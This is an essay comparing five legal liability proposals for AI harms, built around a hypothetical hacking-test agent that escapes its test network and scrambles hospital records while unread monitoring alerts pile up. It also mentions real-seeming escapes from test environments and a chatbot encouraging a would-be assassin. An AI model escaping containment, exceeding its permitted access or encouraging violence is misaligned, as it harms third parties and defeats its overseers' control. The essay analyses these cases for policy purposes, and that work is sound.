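Suppose a developer is testing how well an AI agent can break into computers. The agent gets out of the closed test network, enters the systems of a hospital in another state and scrambles thousands of patient records. The developer's monitoring software raised an alert when the agent first connected to an outside network, but the alert went into a queue that nobody was reading. No patient dies, and the damage comes to $100 million.

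Under current US law, the developer is probably not guilty of hacking, because nobody there intended the agent to enter the hospital's computers. Five proposals would change how the law treats such cases, and each would give the unread alert a different weight.

### Treating the AI system as an employee

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes a proposal by Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, to extend respondeat superior to software. A company that controls an AI system and benefits from what it does would be liable for the system's conduct as if the system were an employee. Existing crimes and penalties would apply, with no new offense or defense. Where a crime requires mens rea, a court would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

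In the hospital case, the developer chose the agent's task, ran it on its own machines and wanted the results. Its lawyers would argue that it had lost control of the agent by the time of the attack. A court would have to reject this argument, because otherwise the companies with the worst containment would face the least liability.

Intent would be harder to prove, because a single break-in does not establish a pattern. If agents had attacked outsiders in a dozen earlier tests and the developer had carried on, a court might infer that it had accepted such attacks. Without that history, the developer would probably not be convicted of hacking. Slabe expects patterns to be difficult to prove and notes that investigating how AI agents behaved is complex and expensive.

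A developer that expected this rule would try to prevent repeated escapes, but it would also have a reason not to keep a clear record of past ones. Reading the alerts would help it only by preventing attacks, because under respondeat superior a company's guilt does not depend on how good its precautions were.

### Judging the AI as if it were a person

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face attack, goes further. Anyone who deploys an AI model would be liable for its actions, in criminal as well as civil law, as if they had acted themselves. If a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. The company could not use its precautions as a defense, and prosecutors would not have to show that the company benefited.

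The developer is therefore guilty if the agent knew that it had left the test and had no permission to enter the hospital's systems. The unread alert does not affect the verdict. Prosecutors would probably rely on the agent's written reasoning to prove what it knew. That would give developers a reason to delete transcripts, or to prefer models that write down less, even though transcripts are one of the best ways to catch a model misbehaving.

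In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to kill the Queen. It answered "That's very wise" and later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, thinks a court would probably have convicted a person who encouraged Chail in the same way. Under the forum post's rule, the company running the chatbot could be guilty too, although nobody was hurt.

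Some replies to the post doubted that it would change much. One pointed out that prosecutors seldom charge a company over a single act by a junior employee, so they might not charge it over a single act by a model either. Another answered that the employee would at least face charges and lose the job, and proposed punishing the model instead by banning the whole model family until the developer had retrained it and shown that it was safer. The developer would lose revenue under such a ban, but so would every business that had built a product on the model. Krook considers punishing AI agents themselves and finds the idea unsatisfying in practice.

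### Reading the company's intent from its systems

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues that a company shows its state of mind in the systems it adopts and operates, a theory called systems intentionality. Suppose billing software charges customers for a service they never receive, and the company keeps using it after complaints. Even if no employee decided to cheat anyone, a court could infer from how the system works that the company intended the charges. The theory is a way to prove mens rea for existing crimes, so it has no penalty of its own.

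In the hospital case, the result depends on why nobody read the alert. If the queue had gone unread for months, the developer was routinely ignoring warnings during its tests, and a court could find it reckless. If the one person on duty had fallen ill that night, the lapse would be much weaker evidence of recklessness. The developer did not set up the system to attack hospitals in either case, so it would probably not be guilty of a crime that requires intent to enter someone else's computer.

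The risk of being found reckless would encourage the developer to staff the alert queue. It might also tempt the developer to install no alerts at all, unless courts also treated running dangerous tests without monitoring as a reckless system.

### Failing to prevent the harm

Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia who worked on its workplace manslaughter laws, proposes a new offense modeled on Britain's offense of failing to prevent fraud. It has two elements and a defense:

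- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything.
- The company developed and deployed the system. Using it internally counts as deployment.
- The company has a defense if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

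Unlike the British model, this offense does not require an underlying crime or an intention to benefit the company. Slabe does not set the threshold or the size of the fine. A court could also order a convicted company to withdraw an AI model, or could put the company on probation while it builds a compliance program.

If $100 million is above the threshold, prosecutors could easily prove both elements against the developer. The developer would then have to persuade a jury that sending alerts nobody read was a reasonable precaution, and it would almost certainly fail. To avoid conviction, it would have needed to hire people to read the alerts and give them the power to stop the test.

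Slabe considered and rejected an offense with no defense, for two main reasons. Convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses, and it could deter useful work. The Supreme Court has also largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Krook disagrees and would make developers strictly liable for offenses involving public harm and systemic risks.

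### Banning the most capable systems

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit some AI systems before they do any harm. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from September 3, 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Prosecutors could argue that models already on sale meet the first part of that definition. The version introduced on September 23 is narrower and covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

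The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans, modifying their own functions or helping to design biological weapons. Casar also wants to halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

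Companies that break these rules would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that the government could seize intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors' summary lists no defense for a company that took precautions.

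The sponsors do not list damaging the hospital's records as a violation, so the developer's guilt depends on how it built the agent and what the agent can do. If the developer trained the agent during the pause with more than 10^25 operations, it is guilty even if the agent never leaves the test network. If the developer had a charter and the agent had no banned abilities, the attack might not violate the bill, though the department could order the developer to disconnect or modify the agent. The unread alert would matter if the department's rules required someone to read it.

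The bill remains in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Some employees of AI companies support it, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group.

### Looking for problems and reporting them

A numerical example can show whether these rules would reward the developer for having its alerts read. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance each year of an incident like the hospital attack. If nobody reads the alerts, investigators trace a quarter of such attacks to the developer. The developer could pay $3 million a year for staff to read the alerts around the clock. This would halve the chance of an attack, but it would also create records and witnesses, so investigators would trace three-quarters of the attacks that still happened.

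The staff would prevent $5 million of harm a year on average, so they are worth their cost to society. Suppose the fine is $400 million for each traced attack, which matches the harm on average when nobody reads the alerts. The developer's expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars, is then:

| Rule | Nobody reads the alerts | Staff read the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty whatever its precautions, with the same fine | 10 | 18 |
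| Guilty whatever its precautions, but with a third of the fine if staff read the alerts | 10 | 8 |
| Guilty only without reasonable precautions, which the court judges correctly | 10 | 3 |

The first row corresponds to the forum post's rule, and to Diamantis's rule once a court has inferred intent. One reply to the post argued that no-fault liability encourages companies to gather evidence about their models' risks, because what a company knows does not affect its guilt. Knowledge does not affect guilt under such a rule, but the evidence can also help investigators trace an attack, so the developer in this example does better if it leaves the queue unread.

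Composite liability, in the second row, would correct the problem. A judge could achieve part of the same effect by giving credit at sentencing for good monitoring.

Slabe's offense, in the third row, gives the strongest incentive to monitor. Because the company has to prove its precautions, it also has a reason to keep records of them. However, unless the victims sue, a careful developer pays nothing for the $5 million of harm that still occurs each year.

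Under Bant's approach, a developer would benefit from reading alerts only if it acted on them. A record showing that managers read repeated warnings and dismissed them could be better evidence of recklessness than a queue of unread alerts.

None of the five proposals includes a reward for self-reporting, so a careless developer that discovered the hospital attack before anyone else would usually do better to keep quiet. If the offense were federal, the Justice Department's leniency toward companies that report themselves would remove much of this problem. But it would also lead to fewer of the public trials of AI safeguards that Slabe hopes for.

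A separate duty to report would help, and Slabe accepts strict liability for a missed reporting deadline. But the duty has to cover the right incidents. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluding that the new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

The superintelligence bill would give a guilty company the least reason to report its own violation, because doing so could end the company. But the bill relies less on companies being honest than the other proposals do, since the new department would inspect the most powerful models itself.

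### Telling real precautions from paper ones

A jury can understand without a technical standard that an alert is useless if nobody reads it. The case is harder if an engineer reads the alert, decides that the outside connection is part of the test, and lets the agent continue. Experts could reasonably disagree about that decision, and the accepted practice might have changed by the time of the trial.

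Under Slabe's offense, the developer might also try to pass off a sham as a precaution, such as paying a contractor $500,000 a year to click "reviewed" on every alert without looking. If courts never wrongly reject real monitoring, they have to detect more than 25% of such shams for real monitoring to cost the developer less than the sham. If they wrongly reject 10% of real monitoring, they have to detect more than 40% of shams. If they wrongly reject more than about 47%, real monitoring costs the developer more than leaving the alerts unread.

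Slabe writes that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about", but this is true only if courts rarely make such mistakes. Courts should be able to judge reasonably well whether alerts were reviewed properly, because a log showing that someone closed each one after two seconds would be evidence against the contractor. They would find it much harder to judge whether a developer had done enough to train a model not to attack outsiders. Official guidance, like Britain's for its fraud offense, would reduce mistakes but need frequent revision.

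Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict civil liability, raises a deeper objection. *Your AI Breaks It?* quotes Anthropic's statement to California lawmakers that best practices in AI safety were still a matter for original research. A developer could therefore follow all of them and still be dangerous. Courts judging negligence usually ask whether a driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court might examine how the developer ran its hacking test without asking whether it should have run the test at all. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for any harm, so it would have to consider that question itself.

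Slabe's defense could cover the point if courts counted postponing a test as a precaution. Juries would then have to weigh the value of the research against its danger, which is much harder than checking whether anyone read an alert.

Under the forum post's rule, a court would not have to judge precautions, but it would have to decide what an AI intended, and there is no settled method for that either. The superintelligence bill sets one clear threshold, at 10^25 operations. Its ban on systems that beat humans in most domains is much less clear, which is a serious weakness in a law that could send people to prison for 20 years.

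### Catastrophes and near misses

Slabe's offense, Diamantis's rule and the forum post's rule all rely mainly on fines, but a developer worth $1.5 trillion cannot pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. The three proposals could still deter such a catastrophe indirectly by punishing smaller failures.

The most developed version of this idea is Weil's proposal for civil law. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have led to an uninsurable catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The hospital attack might qualify if the same agent could have shut down hospitals across the country.

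How well this works depends on how many near misses there are. If there are 100 for every $10 trillion catastrophe, and victims sue successfully over each one, damages of $100 billion per near miss would make the developer bear the whole risk. If there are only five, the damages per near miss would have to be $2 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. Weil accepts this limit and suggests the government may need to approve AI systems in advance if near misses turn out to be rare.

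Another obstacle is that American law limits punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the damage to the hospital were $100 million, punitive damages would normally have to stay below $1 billion. A criminal statute could tie the fine to the risk the developer created, and Slabe's offense would allow that, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. In either a civil or a criminal case, a court would have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen.

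The superintelligence bill is the only one of the five proposals designed to apply before a catastrophe, and its prison terms do not depend on what the company can pay. But a developer that has secretly built a banned system faces dissolution whether it then deletes the system or releases it, so only the executives' sentences could give it a reason to stop. Prosecutors might also hesitate to dissolve a company that thousands of employees and millions of customers depend on.

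### Poorer companies and other countries

The deterrence trap is worse for poorer companies. In the example, a large developer that leaves a queue unread faces $10 million a year in expected fines, but a startup with $20 million in assets faces at most $500,000. Several replies to the forum post predicted that developers would set up shell companies to hold the liability.

Outside contractors could have the same effect. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments run by third parties. The forum post's rule makes whoever deploys the model liable, so a developer might leave its most dangerous tests to a contractor with little to lose. Slabe's offense applies to a company that "developed and deployed" the system. The contractor did not develop the system, and the developer would argue that it did not deploy it. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover both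 companies, with each responsible for the precautions it could take.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a similar problem. The forum post would hold the user who runs the model responsible, so a company could reduce its liability by publishing a dangerous model rather than keeping control of it. Under Slabe's offense, publishing counts as deployment, so the original developer remains responsible. But on a narrow reading, a company that downloads the model and removes its safeguards has not developed it.

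Any of the proposals could lead some developers to move abroad. Moving would not necessarily protect them under the four that depend on harm or on a crime, because a foreign developer whose agent damaged an American hospital could still face charges. Collecting the fine would be difficult if the developer had no American assets. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's civil judgments. Criminal fines would be harder to include in such treaties, because courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties.

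The pressure to move would be greatest under the superintelligence bill, because it prohibits the work itself. If a company in California stopped, a rival in Shanghai could continue. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls in the meantime. Slabe's defense creates much less pressure to leave, because a developer can keep working as long as it can prove it was careful.

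### Tort law, regulation and certification

Tort law can also make developers careful, and the hospital could probably sue the developer already. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give a very similar example, in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm that escapes the test and damages machines around the world. They think it plausible that the company would be liable for failing to take reasonable care. An unread alert would be strong evidence of negligence, which the hospital would not need to prove under Weil's strict liability.

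The weakness of civil liability is that victims have to bring the case. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe considers this a sensible choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. Prosecutors can act even if a victim prefers not to. A victim may also never learn that an AI system was involved, and police can obtain evidence that a victim such as a hospital cannot.

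van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Causation is hard to prove when several companies handle a model, cases can take years, and most settle before a court sets a standard. They still want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support it afterwards. Courts can adapt to a new technology case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Weil is more skeptical of regulation, and argues that no regulator knows which rules would make advanced AI safe, short of a global ban above some level of capability.

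That is not true of monitoring alerts, though it may be true of how to train a safe model. A regulator could require developers to have someone read serious alerts within half an hour, and an inspector could find violations before any AI agent caused harm. Slabe's proposed offense applies only after harm occurs. Congress could also make it a crime to willfully run dangerous tests without working monitoring, using the Bank Secrecy Act as a model. Slabe cites that law as a precedent but does not propose copying it.

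Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has proposed that developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government licenses. In return, developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could write detailed standards and update them faster than a legislature, which would help with the hardest part of Slabe's defense. But a body that depends on developers' fees may be lenient with them, so the scheme would depend heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licenses.

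Ball's protection would not cover the hospital attack, because the attack involved no customer misuse. Extending it to such cases would remove the threat of a lawsuit where the developer controls every precaution. A certificate would be more useful as evidence under Slabe's offense. It could help a developer show that its monitoring met a recognized standard, but prosecutors could still prove that nobody was reading the alerts on the night of the attack.
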